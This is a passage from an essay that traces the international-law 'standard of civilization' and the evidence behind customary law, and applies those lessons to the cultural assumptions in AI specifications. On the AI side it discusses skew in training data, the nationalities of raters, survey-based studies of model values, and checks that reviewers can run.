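Antony Anghie writes in *Das Mass der Zivilisation* (2017), published by the Berlin cultural centre HKW, that Europeans told other states they could win sovereignty by meeting the standard. Japan accepted this offer and, as was ordinary for an admitted state, left the standard in place for its neighbours. It had already imposed consular jurisdiction on Korea in 1876, while still subject to it at home, and it obtained one-sided rights in China in 1896.

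### How lawyers dropped the standard

The states of the Americas, many of which had long resented foreign intervention on behalf of foreign residents, wrote a different test into the Montevideo Convention of 1933. A state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The Convention does not mention mores or Western codes. It also bars foreigners from claiming more extensive rights than nationals, the opposite of what consular jurisdiction allowed.

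The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. It opens membership to peace-loving states that, in the organisation's judgment, are able and willing to carry out their obligations. This test resembles Lorimer's requirement of the will and power to reciprocate, but drops his criteria of religion and race. Existing members still decide who meets it. The Charter also left the colonies in place. In its 1960 resolution against colonial rule, the General Assembly rejected the argument that some peoples were not ready for independence, saying that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delay. The UN grew from 51 members at its foundation to 127 by 1970.

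The word "civilized" outlasted the doctrine and still appears in Article 38(1)(c) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, which requires the judges to apply "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations" alongside treaties and custom. These are principles that national legal systems share, such as the rule that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Eight of the ten members of the League of Nations committee that proposed the phrase in 1920 came from Europe or the United States. Another member was Adatci Mineichirō of Japan, whose country had got rid of its last foreign courts only 21 years before. Albert de Lapradelle of France thought the adjective was unnecessary because law implies civilization.

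In 1969, Fouad Ammoun, a Lebanese judge at the Court, attacked the phrase in a separate opinion on a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf. He called the distinction between civilized and uncivilized nations a legacy of colonialism, from a time when a few powers made rules for everyone. He argued that it was incompatible with the equality of states under the Charter, and read the clause as though it covered all nations.

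The International Law Commission, which began discussing general principles in 2019, has replaced "civilized nations" in its own text. The draft in its *General principles of law* (2025) requires recognition "by the community of nations", an expression that also appears in the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. During the 2025 debate, a member of the Commission called the old phrase a "highly inappropriate, anachronistic term". Brazil also considered it outdated but preferred "community of States" to the new wording, according to government comments the Commission published in January 2025.

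The Commission adopted this text on 27 April 2026 and finished the commentaries in July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It then sent the conclusions to the General Assembly. *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?* (Weinem, 2026) reports that the main criticism from states concerned another point, whether general principles can arise within international law itself as well as from national laws. A less noticeable change may matter as much as the new phrase. In 2021 the Commission's rapporteur proposed looking for principles common to the "principal" legal systems of the world, but the adopted text uses "various". A lawyer surveying only the principal systems can stop after a few European ones and perhaps the American.

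### What is left of it

The Statute still contains the phrase "civilized nations". Amending the Statute takes the same procedure as amending the Charter, including ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, and nobody has thought changing the adjective worth that effort. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights also contains the phrase.

The US Supreme Court applied a similar standard in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Men acting for US drug agents had kidnapped a Mexican doctor and taken him to Texas. He later sued one of them under a 1789 statute that lets foreigners sue over violations of the law of nations. The Court held that such a claim must rest on a norm "accepted by the civilized world" and defined about as precisely as eighteenth-century offences such as piracy. The doctor lost because no such norm covered a detention of less than a day.

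The justices were surely not trying to bring back Lorimer's zones. The phrase was probably a stock expression from older cases, and a judge today can read it as meaning all states. "Mainstream" in an AI specification can be read just as broadly, and nobody meant it to exclude anyone, but whether it does depends on whose practice the person applying it thinks of first.

### Whether the standard has returned

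Fidler argues that the standard has come back in liberal terms since the end of the Cold War, with new conditions that match the old ones. The old standard protected the rights of Westerners abroad, and international law now requires civil and political rights for everyone. Western powers once made other countries admit foreign traders, and those countries now face pressure from trade agreements and lenders to open their markets to goods, services and capital. Officials now speak of "good governance" and "the rule of law" where their predecessors asked for an organised bureaucracy and Western courts. Fidler thinks the new standard reaches further into domestic government, because the old one largely left governments free to treat their own subjects as they liked.

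Anghie's work supports the same conclusion. He describes how European lawyers first set "uncivilized" states apart and then developed institutions to civilize them. In a 2005 book, he argues that the same pattern continued in the League of Nations' supervision of former colonies and in later programmes of economic reform. Each time, one culture's arrangements are treated as universal and another's as local deviations that lawyers offer to correct.

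Fidler does not simply condemn what he describes. He suggests that states with similar institutions may be able to sustain a stronger international law, and he quotes Gong's view that some standard of civilization will survive in any diverse and unequal international society. He also expects critics to say that parts of modern international law have no nineteenth-century precedent, and challenges them to explain the dominance of liberal ideas another way.

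The critics can point out that powerful states are now subject to the rules too. No foreign court could judge Britain in 1880, but the European Court of Human Rights has found against it hundreds of times. States choose whether to join human rights treaties and can enter reservations. A country that violates them keeps its standing as a state. North Korea, for example, has held its UN seat since 1991. The liberal order also looks less dominant than it did when Fidler wrote. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States, which did more than any other country to build the system, blocked the appointment of judges.

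The claim seems right about some practices and wrong about others. It fits the loan conditions of the 1980s and 1990s well. Rich countries held most of the votes at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, seldom borrowed from either, and required poor countries to privatise industries and cut subsidies. It fits human rights treaties badly, because the states that promoted them are bound by the same texts. It partly fits enforcement, because a few powerful governments still largely decide which violations lead to sanctions or bombing.

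### Three questions for a clause

Using one's own habits as a criterion is not always wrong. A chess club can insist on its own etiquette, and its members can decide who has met it, because someone who stays away loses very little. The standard of civilization did so much damage because the states that judged others by their own habits also attached heavy losses to failure. For an AI clause, the comparable questions are:

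- Do the criteria describe the habits of one particular group?
- Does that group, or someone it chose, decide who meets them?
- Do people who fail lose standing?

A phrase in an AI specification doesn't take away anyone's courts or customs houses, so "standing" has a narrower meaning here. A group has standing if its usage can serve as evidence of what is normal or right, rather than being treated by the model only as something to explain to other people. A clause that gets three yeses may still be defensible, but the drafter can't defend it by saying that everyone accepts it, because its wording determines who counts as "everyone".

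"Mainstream", as OpenAI's Model Spec used it in 2025, does fairly badly on this check. Whether it describes one group's habits depends on the training text and the people who rated the answers, so a reviewer who hasn't examined those can give only a provisional answer. A model that OpenAI trained determines what counts as mainstream, and members of the tradition in question have no part in the decision. How much a tradition loses by being left out depends on how the word is used. The loss is small where the word only prompts the model to add background, though it still resembles Oppenheim's partial membership.

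Suppose a woman in Jakarta asks how parents usually divide their property among their children. Indonesia has Islamic, customary and civil-code rules of inheritance side by side. A model that answers "equally" and then adds a paragraph on Islamic law has discussed that law without using it to decide what is usual. People whose norms are left out in this way lose more when acceptance determines how much space a view gets or whether it counts as valid at all.

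A drafter can avoid much of this by making the criterion depend on the user. An instruction to "give background on any tradition the user may not know" would have the model explain baby showers to the woman in Jakarta and Islamic inheritance to someone in Ohio, and no tradition would have to pass a test first.

The exception for fundamental violations of human rights does better on the first question, at least if the drafter ties it to named instruments, because most of the world's states have accepted those and no single region can now claim them as its own. It does worse on the question of who decides, because it leaves the judgment to the model alone, whereas states that accept the treaties also elect the committees that monitor them. Failing also has a real consequence, since the model stops being neutral and calls the practice wrong.

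A reviewer can check whether the model applies the exception evenly by asking paired questions. One pair could be about marriage at sixteen with a parent's consent, in Niger and in an American state that allows it. Another could be about months of solitary confinement in an Iranian prison and in an American one. UN rules on the treatment of prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than fifteen days in a row in any country. If the model condemns the practice in one country but gives both sides of the argument for the other, it is applying the exception only to outsiders.

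The reviewer should also check that a country's objectionable conduct in one area doesn't reduce the weight given to its usage in unrelated areas. Western governments said they couldn't trust Japanese courts, but Japan also lost control of its tariffs, which had nothing to do with courts. A model would make the equivalent mistake if it rightly classified a country's treatment of women as a violation of human rights, and then gave less weight to that country's usage on hospitality or the care of old people.

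### The objection from slavery

Some thresholds seem right no matter who first stated them. Slavery would be just as wrong if one region had banned it a century before the others. On this view, the three questions concern only where a rule came from, and applying them could protect a cruel practice because a European was the first to object to it.

The objection is right that a rule's origin doesn't settle whether the rule is justified. The ban on slavery is justified regardless of European approval, because enslaved people had every reason to reject slavery, and many of them fought it. Haiti, founded by former slaves, permanently abolished slavery in its 1805 constitution, 60 years before the United States did. The ban is now also a peremptory norm of international law. A drafter should keep it in the specification even if the clause gets three yeses.

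But even when a rule is right, it still matters who applies it and what happens to those who fail it. A slavery test applied to every state would have kept the United States out of the Family of Nations until 1865 and Brazil until 1888, and it would have expelled Leopold's Congo. Ethiopia promised to suppress slavery when it joined the League of Nations in 1923, but it moved slowly. In 1935 Mussolini's government told the League that slavery was one reason Ethiopia was unfit for membership, and then invaded. The charge about slavery was largely true, but it gave Italy no right to rule the country.

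A clause on slavery in an AI specification should therefore specify the conduct and apply to every state, past or present. The model should be as plain about Leopold's Congo as about slavery in Ethiopia, and it should not judge everything else those societies did by these wrongs.

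## Gather the evidence of practice and find whose is missing

Today every state's practice counts towards customary international law, but some governments' records are much easier to find than others'. A rule can therefore rest on the records of a few states, even though nobody decided to leave the others out. The same can happen when a developer trains a model on whatever text is available and then tells it to follow accepted norms.

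### What American judges cite

US federal judges sometimes have to decide what international custom requires, for instance when a foreigner sues a company over torture abroad. *Finding Customary International Law* (Scoville, 2016) examines the evidence they use. It covers the reported federal opinions from the Supreme Court's *Sosa* decision of 2004 up to July 2015, except those that only followed binding precedent. These 120 or so opinions contain more than 250 conclusions about custom. For each conclusion, Scoville recorded the type and nationality of every source the judge cited, including sources the judge rejected. In *Sosa*, the Court had told judges to examine claims about custom carefully, so these opinions should be among their best work.

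The median conclusion rested on five sources. Of the citations, 48% were to domestic US sources, 28% to treaties, international courts and international organisations, 19% to scholars and other outside experts, and only 4% to the practice of foreign governments. US sources made up 89% of the citations to national governments. Britain accounted for 3%, and Russia and France for 2% each, mostly for steps they took jointly with the United States just after the Second World War. On this evidence, judges found that a customary rule existed 76% of the time.

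Most of the domestic citations were to earlier, non-binding decisions of other federal courts. In 2009, for example, a court in California dismissed a claim by residents of Papua New Guinea that the mining company Rio Tinto had broken international law by damaging the environment on the island of Bougainville. The court found no customary rule against such damage and cited only American decisions. The court may well have been right, but if each judge relies on earlier judges who did the same, none of them examines what other states do.

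Scoville thinks the main reason is practical. Evidence of foreign practice is scattered across many countries and languages, and a judge who finds a Chinese statute still needs a translation and some idea of how the statute works in context. The lawyers' briefs seldom help. Much of what judges can find depends on commercial databases, and at the time a standard academic account with Westlaw, a major database, included Korean cases but no Japanese ones. Habit probably contributes too, since American judges cite American precedent in all their other work and few had to study international law.

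He also suggests a psychological cause, the false-consensus effect. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions and habits, partly because they mostly meet people like themselves. A judge who spends all day with American lawyers may therefore assume the rest of the world agrees and see no need to check. Citation counts can't confirm this explanation, but it is at least as plausible for someone drafting an AI specification in San Francisco, who has no opposing lawyer to object.

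Judges could avoid much of the work of surveying state practice by relying on scholars who have already done it. But 61% of the judges' citations to outside experts were to Americans, and they never cited a Chinese, Japanese, Indonesian, Pakistani or Russian author. Scoville also examined the sources behind more than seventy of the books, articles and briefs that the judges had cited. The books and articles mostly cited other scholars, and 83% of their citations to governments were to the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or a Western European country. The pattern was much the same in work on piracy and jurisdiction, so political commitment to human rights doesn't seem to explain it.

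In one exception, a case about the financing of terrorism, the legal scholar Stefan Talmon submitted evidence from governments across Africa, Asia and Latin America that states had not agreed on what terrorism means. The court dismissed this evidence and found a customary rule anyway.

Scoville's figures measure citations, so they can't show how often judges got the law wrong. The treaties and UN materials may also indirectly reflect other states' views. Most of the conclusions agreed with what American lawyers already believed about custom, but that agreement is weak evidence that the conclusions were right if the lawyers learned from the same books.

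### International courts and unpublished archives

Choi and Gulati (2016), in *Customary International Law*, made a similar count for the International Court of Justice, its predecessor and a few other tribunals. According to Scoville's summary, treaties made up nearly 33% of the sources, earlier decisions of international tribunals 16%, and actions by states 8%. Choi and Gulati write in the abstract of a 2015 draft that international courts "ignore" the textbook test for custom.

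Relying on treaties is less parochial than relying on one's own courts, because many states negotiate treaties and decide whether to join them. But a treaty records what governments promised, which may not be what they do. Choi and Gulati didn't track nationality, so their figures don't show whether the other sources came from a few countries.

National courts outside the United States take shortcuts too. The Dutch Supreme Court once treated an article of a UN convention on state immunity as custom because the convention's preamble described immunity as generally accepted. A Belgian appeal court consulted the drafting records and decided the same article was not custom.

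Even a diligent court would have trouble finding the practice of poorer states. Chimni (2018), in *Customary International Law: A Third World Perspective*, points out that many of these states don't systematically collect and publish it. The US State Department issues a digest of American practice every year, but a small foreign ministry may lack both the money and the staff to do the same, and translation adds to the cost. The International Law Commission raised the problem in 1949 and was still getting few replies to its requests for material when it worked on the 2018 conclusions. Machine translation has since removed much of the language barrier, but it doesn't help with records that ministries haven't released.

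Missing records also hide disagreement. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, said in 2000 that a customary rule does not normally need most states to participate if those that do are representative enough and there is no significant dissent. Chimni objects that dissent by most of the world's states may not be on record. He also argues, more controversially, that custom as a whole serves global capitalism, but his point about missing records does not depend on that claim.

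### How text reaches a model

Training text passes through several filters before a model learns from it, and the first is who writes it. About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet, and most of those who do never publish a web page. Wikipedia is in nearly every training corpus, and surveys have repeatedly found that a large majority of its editors are men. Outsiders write much of the available text about some groups. For example, foreign journalists, soldiers and aid workers wrote much of the English text on Afghan jirgas.

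The next filter is whether a practice is recorded digitally and open to collection. Jirga elders usually announce their decisions aloud. Families in many countries now arrange weddings and settle quarrels in private chat groups, which web crawlers can't enter. As a result, the public web contains less ordinary conduct than its size suggests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that C4, a widely used English web corpus, leans heavily on Wikipedia, patents and US newspapers. Patents are good evidence of how people describe technical objects, but they contain very little about social conduct, such as how to treat a guest.

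Language narrows the evidence further. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of those pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below divides one by the other, so a value of 1 means proportional representation.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Ratio |
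|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

Japanese has more web pages per speaker than English, so the web seems to reflect wealth and early internet access at least as much as Western culture. But English has more than six times as many pages as any other language, so English-speaking habits will be the most common examples available to a model that has to infer what is normal.

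Those habits are also not a fair sample of English speakers, who include large numbers of Indians and Nigerians. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a structural bias toward American English, partly by auditing six common training corpora, including Wikipedia and C4.

Developers then decide how much of each language to use. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a developer's report on a trillion-parameter model, says that 4% of the pretraining corpus was in languages other than English and Chinese, and about half of that was in Romance languages. It justifies this mixture by its effect on English and Chinese test scores. Extra text in Romance and Germanic languages did little harm to those scores, while lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic or Japanese, could do considerable harm. If the developer had also tested the model's knowledge of Arab customs,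 the best mixture might have been different.

The trade-off may not be necessary. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that giving the smaller languages a larger share of the training data improved a three-billion-parameter model's results in English.

Shares can also change by accident. *TokEval* (2026), a project on how models split text into pieces, sampled the multilingual part of its training data document by document, with weights meant to match the source corpus. Because document lengths differ between languages, Russian rose from 33% to 54% of that part, and Chinese fell from 12% to 4%. A reviewer who read only the description of the source corpus would have got both languages' shares badly wrong.

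The next step is filtering by content, which the builders of C4 did by removing pages using lists of banned sites and offensive words. Researchers who examined C4 in 2021 found that its word list removed text in African American English at several times the rate of text in white American English, and also removed many harmless pages about gay people. The multilingual version of C4 contains 2.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English. It contains only 600,000 tokens of Javanese, about as much text as a few novels, though the language has more than 60 million speakers.

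Quality filters may remove still more evidence of practice. FineWeb-Edu, a popular English dataset, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational, and the classifier learned from ratings by one of Meta's Llama models. A forum where people complain about their in-laws would probably score badly, even though it would contain more evidence about family duties than most textbooks do.

Finally, people rate a model's answers during post-training. If most raters come from rich Western countries, training will favour those countries' assumptions, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. But raters' nationalities alone can mislead. In 2022 OpenAI published a small survey of contractors who had rated answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly because their ratings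 agreed with its researchers' ratings, and had given them written instructions, so the Bangladeshi contractors' ratings are weak evidence of what Bangladeshis accept.

### Whose answers models give

Researchers can test whose views a model reflects by giving it questions that pollsters have asked people. Two projects from 2023, *GlobalOpinionQA* and *Which Humans?*, established this approach and found that American models answered most like people in the United States and culturally similar countries. They left open whether models built elsewhere would do the same.

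Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. The models completed a moral questionnaire with 36 statements on themes such as care, loyalty and purity. They also answered 19 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, and with a Chinese identity, an American identity or none, 20 times in each condition. The researchers compared the averages with answers from about 500 people per country on the moral questionnaire, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans on the survey questions. They measured similarity by comparing which items respondents rated higher than others, on a scale from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones.

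All 20 models answered the survey questions more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. Their similarity to the Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by about 0.04, and so did matching the assigned identity.

A few topics account for much of the difference. The models and the Americans gave very high ratings to statements about caring for others. They also rated homosexuality and casual sex as easier to justify than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as harder to justify. On average, the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly easier to justify than the American models did. China's requirement to uphold core socialist values hasn't made these models' answers resemble those of Chinese people.

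The comparison covers only two countries, so "more like Americans" doesn't mean that Americans are the closest match. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. Chinese answers may vary more, which would make them harder for anyone to resemble. But the difference was much larger for every model, so this variation can't fully explain why the models were closer to Americans.

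A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues covered far more countries and found that five GPT models came closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* says the study found this whatever cultural context the prompt specified. But *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same study that naming a country improved the match for 71–81% of countries in the later models, so users could partly change the Western default. Liu and colleagues' own audit of more than 20 Chinese and Western models found that neither group did well across cultures, and that the models under-represented younger people, a gap that a reviewer who checks only for missing countries would not notice.

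How much a user can change a model's answers depends on how the question is worded. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 13 combinations of language and country, from Arabic in Egypt to Spanish in Mexico. They asked each question in the local language in four ways: with no country mentioned, with a note that the user came from the country, with an instruction to answer as a person from there, and with a request to predict how such a person would answer.

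Translation alone did not help, and it left three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people interviewed in that language than the models' default English answers were. Prediction worked best for three of the four models, while no framing stood out for Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's average distance from the national answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270 when it was asked to predict those answers, but only to 0.336 when it was told where the user came from. The gains were mostly on topics such as religion and gender roles. The models still had difficulty with trust in institutions and views on democracy.

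GPT-5.4 has more information about what Egyptians or Indians think than it uses when one of them asks it a question. This matters for appeals to usage because a clause like "follow accepted norms" may produce the model's default answer, while "work out what people in this place accept" may produce a more accurate one.

Not every study finds a strong American tilt. A 2025 comparison of ten models and 20 countries by Sukiennik and colleagues found that the models mostly took a moderate position between cultures, although the United States was still the best match. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that some models' answers also varied by language, and were more traditional in Hindi than in English.

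### Text, raters or survey method

Part of the skew could come from the way researchers measure it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models and varied the procedure. For comparison, the average squared difference between two countries' answers is 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. A model from the French company Mistral scored 0.022 against Americans when it reasoned before answering and he sampled many answers, which is about as close as two Western countries are to each other. When he took only its most probable response, it scored 0.188, much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

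Libovický also checked whether the models' answers were linked in the way people's are. People who want religion to have a larger role in society, for example, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral model's answers were linked too rigidly. In this respect it was further from Americans than any two human populations were from each other, even with the settings that made its average answers look most American. It is therefore too strong to say that such a model "has American values". His models were small, and larger ones may behave more like people.

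The study by Wedgwood and colleagues has a related weakness. Its 21,008 answers include only one for each combination of model, question, country and framing, and a single answer can't match a divided population. If half a country says yes and half says no, either answer is 0.5 away. The improvement from asking for a prediction is informative, but the remaining distance isn't a reliable measure of bias.

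There is good evidence that the text a model learns from affects its values. According to Libovický, a 2024 study by Kazemi and colleagues linked 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o reflected a society's values to the amount of digital material in that society's main language. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score another model's answers during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured language about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured language about communion with others. The difference persisted when the ratings and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the pretrained models. Recruiting more varied raters may therefore correct less than a developer hopes.

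Post-training probably matters as well. Haslett and colleagues suspect that training models to be harmless pushes them to rate care highly, as Americans do. They add that Chinese companies may have trained models on the output of American ones, which would pass on the effects of the American models' post-training. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, further training on diverse data preserved more cultural variation than training on human ratings did. If a model can predict Egyptian opinion but doesn't use it by default, a shortage of Egyptian text can't be the whole problem.

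The default skew is probably real, since different teams have found it in many models and with different questionnaires, but its size is much less certain. It is also unclear how much of the skew comes from text and how much from raters, because none of these experiments varied only the raters' nationality. A developer could do that by training copies of one pretrained model, each on ratings from a different country, such as Brazil, Indonesia or the United States.

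### Checks a reviewer can run

Most of these checks need no access to the model's internals, and a reviewer can do the first in an afternoon.

1. List the evidence for the clause by country and type of source, as Scoville did for judges. If nearly all of it comes from two or three countries, the clause describes their usage, however general its wording. If there is nothing to list, the drafter was relying on intuition, and the false-consensus effect is a serious risk.

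2. Ask the developer for the share of each language and type of source before and after each filtering step. This separates people who never appeared in the data from people whom a filter removed, and the second problem is much cheaper to fix. Where the developer won't say, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) offers a substitute, which is to have the model generate 100,000 random passages and count the languages. The method assumes that the output resembles the training data, and the paper tests that assumption against the published figures for Llama 2. It can't distinguish an American writer from a Nigerian one.

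3. Ask where the raters lived, what instructions they had, and what happened to raters who disagreed with the rest. If the developer dropped them, a list of nationalities says little about whose views shaped the answers.

4. Ask the model a question twice and compare both answers with a survey. For example, ask whether adult children should live with their parents until they marry, and then how most people in Egypt would answer. If only the prediction is accurate, the model has the knowledge, and rewording the clause to name the place may be enough. If both are wrong, it needs better sources.

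5. Repeat the test with reworded questions, with and without reasoning, and with many sampled answers. If the closest country keeps changing, the reviewer shouldn't claim that the model has any nation's values.

6. If the developer can provide the pretrained model, run the same comparison on it and on the finished one. A skew that is already present points to the text, and one that appears later points to the raters or the written principles. Pretrained models often don't answer questions directly, so the reviewer may have to compare how they complete sentences.

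7. Include a norm that has changed in the last ten or twenty years. As its title suggests, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found models better at differences between countries than at change within them. A model may describe the right country as it was a generation ago.

The reviewer will often find no evidence from some places. Scoville advises judges in that position to hold that the party relying on a rule hasn't proved it, rather than that no such rule exists. Suppose a clause assumes that students may call their teachers by their first names, and the drafter has evidence from Sweden and the United States but none from Senegal. The reviewer should write "no evidence from Senegal", and the drafter can then limit the clause or ask some Senegalese teachers.

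## Separate what people do from what they accept as binding

Suppose the reviewer has good evidence that Swedish students call their teachers by their first names. This establishes a practice, but it doesn't show that anyone in Sweden would think it wrong for a student to say "Ms Lindqvist". Whether people consider the practice binding is a separate question, that of *opinio juris*, and the reviewer has to ask it whenever a clause uses a habit as a reason to correct or refuse a user.

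### How courts look for a sense of obligation

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that only the state whose flag a ship flies may bring criminal charges over a collision. It pointed out that other states' criminal courts rarely heard such cases, and inferred that states had tacitly agreed to leave them to the flag state.

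The judges rejected the inference. According to the judgment, reproduced on the website WorldCourts, France's evidence showed at most that states had often refrained from prosecuting. This would establish a custom only if they had refrained because they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". A prosecutor might also drop a case for a practical reason, such as the witnesses having sailed home. France and Germany had also not protested when Italian and Belgian courts took up similar collision cases, which was evidence against such a duty.

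The judges were evenly divided, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. States reversed the result by treaty in the 1950s, but the reasoning about abstention survived.

The present Court applied it in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands disputed the North Sea seabed with West Germany. They claimed that custom required equidistance, meaning a boundary on which every point is equally far from the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have left it with a small share. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries that states had drawn, or planned to draw, this way.

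The International Court of Justice (1969) considered why those states might have chosen equidistance. More than half had joined, or were about to join, a 1958 convention that included the method, so they were presumably applying the convention. The motives of the rest were unknown, and the Court found "not a shred of evidence" that they had felt obliged. The method's practical advantages would explain their choice just as well. Many more examples would not have helped, because frequency alone doesn't show a sense of duty.

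In 1986, the Court faced the opposite problem in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which concerned a rule that states often break. The United States had armed and trained the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that custom forbids states to intervene in each other's internal affairs, although it acknowledged that violations were "not infrequent". Statements accepting the principle were easy to find, but the Court still asked whether practice matched them closely enough.

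To answer this, the International Court of Justice examined how intervening states had justified their actions. American officials had sometimes given political reasons for intervening in a country, such as its ideology or its level of armament. But their legal defence was collective self-defence, an established exception, and they had never claimed a new legal right to support a rebellion whose cause seemed good. Nicaragua, which had sympathised with rebels in El Salvador, had not claimed such a right either. The Court said it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward. It treated the interventions as breaches of a rule that remained in force.

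The same reasoning works outside law. Suppose two drivers each stop in a disabled bay for two minutes. The one who says he was only there for two minutes accepts that the bay is for disabled people, while the one who says nobody should have to respect such bays does not accept this.

The clearest proof of *opinio juris* is an official statement that the law requires, permits or forbids something. According to the United Nations commentaries on the 2018 conclusions, lawyers can also use protests that call another state's conduct unlawful, national judgments, and the published opinions of government legal advisers, unless the government rejected the advice. Conduct is better evidence when it goes against the state's own interests. Remarks officials make casually or in anger usually carry less weight.

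A state's comments on its own vote can also matter. In 1965 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration against intervention, but called it "only a statement of political intention". In *Nicaragua* the Court noted this comment and relied more on a 1970 declaration that repeated the main points, because the American representative had made no such comment about it.

### Two circles and a double count

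The requirement of *opinio juris* has a well-known logical problem. If a practice becomes law only when states follow it believing it is already law, the first states to follow it must be mistaken or lying. In 1945, for example, President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast, though no existing rule gave coastal states that right. Other governments made similar claims, and by 1969 the International Court of Justice was treating Truman's proclamation as the source of the law on the subject.

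The International Law Commission mostly avoids the problem by dealing only with existing rules. A lawyer in 1969 needed to know only what governments accepted that year. Another answer is to treat the first claim as an offer, which becomes law if enough other states accept it.

In a 2018 reply to Chimni, the American law professor Brian Lepard changes which belief is required. He proposes that a customary rule arises when states generally believe it desirable to have an authoritative rule "now or in the near future". This removes the paradox, since a government can want a rule that doesn't exist yet. But wanting a rule is weaker than accepting that it is already binding. For example, a government could sincerely want a general ban on spying and still spy until the ban took effect.

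The second circle is more practical. A lawyer who can't find any statements may infer the belief from the practice and then use that belief to show that the practice is law. The Commission's conclusions forbid using the practice to prove both elements in this way. The International Law Association came close to allowing it in 2000, when it said, in a passage Chimni quotes, that with enough practice the need to show the subjective element "is likely to be dispensed with".

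Official statements create a risk of double counting. If a government says at the United Nations that torture is illegal, the speech counts as practice because it is an official act, and it also expresses a legal view. A lawyer who counts it twice could prove a ban on torture from a hundred speeches, even if the police in all hundred countries torture suspects. The Commission avoids this by requiring a separate examination of the speeches for each element, and it suggests that statements are often more useful as evidence of acceptance. The US government also insisted on separate proof in its 2007 response to a large Red Cross study of the customary laws of war. It had an interest in doing so, because the study treated some rules as custom that came from treaties the United States had not joined.

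AI developers can argue in circles too. A company may give raters written guidelines and then cite their ratings as evidence that people accept the guidelines. Or its model may tell millions of users that something is normal, some of them repeat it online, and the next model learns from what they wrote. A reviewer can guard against both by checking whether the evidence of acceptance is older than the developer's rule.

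### Practice-led and acceptance-led custom

Scholars disagree about whether practice or acceptance should prevail when the two conflict. Torture is the standard example, because many governments use it and almost none defends it. A lawyer who puts practice first has trouble explaining why custom bans torture at all, while one who puts acceptance first can cite governments' denials as evidence that they accept the ban, as the International Court of Justice did with excuses in *Nicaragua*.

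The argument for relying on practice is that conduct is harder to fake than speech, and that law based on conduct stays close to what states will actually do. Chimni mentions several American scholars, including Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who object that the more recent emphasis on acceptance could greatly expand customary law. Bin Cheng took that emphasis to its extreme in 1965, when he argued that unanimously supported UN resolutions could create "instant" custom for outer space, where only two countries had much practice. The Commission's commentaries reject instant custom outright.

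Anthea Roberts tried to reconcile the two sides in 2001. She proposed judging a possible rule by its fit with states' conduct and statements and by its moral substance, so that a strong moral case could make up for weaker practice. This probably describes fairly well how judges reason about torture, but it also gives the judge's own morality a role that the two-element test was meant to limit.

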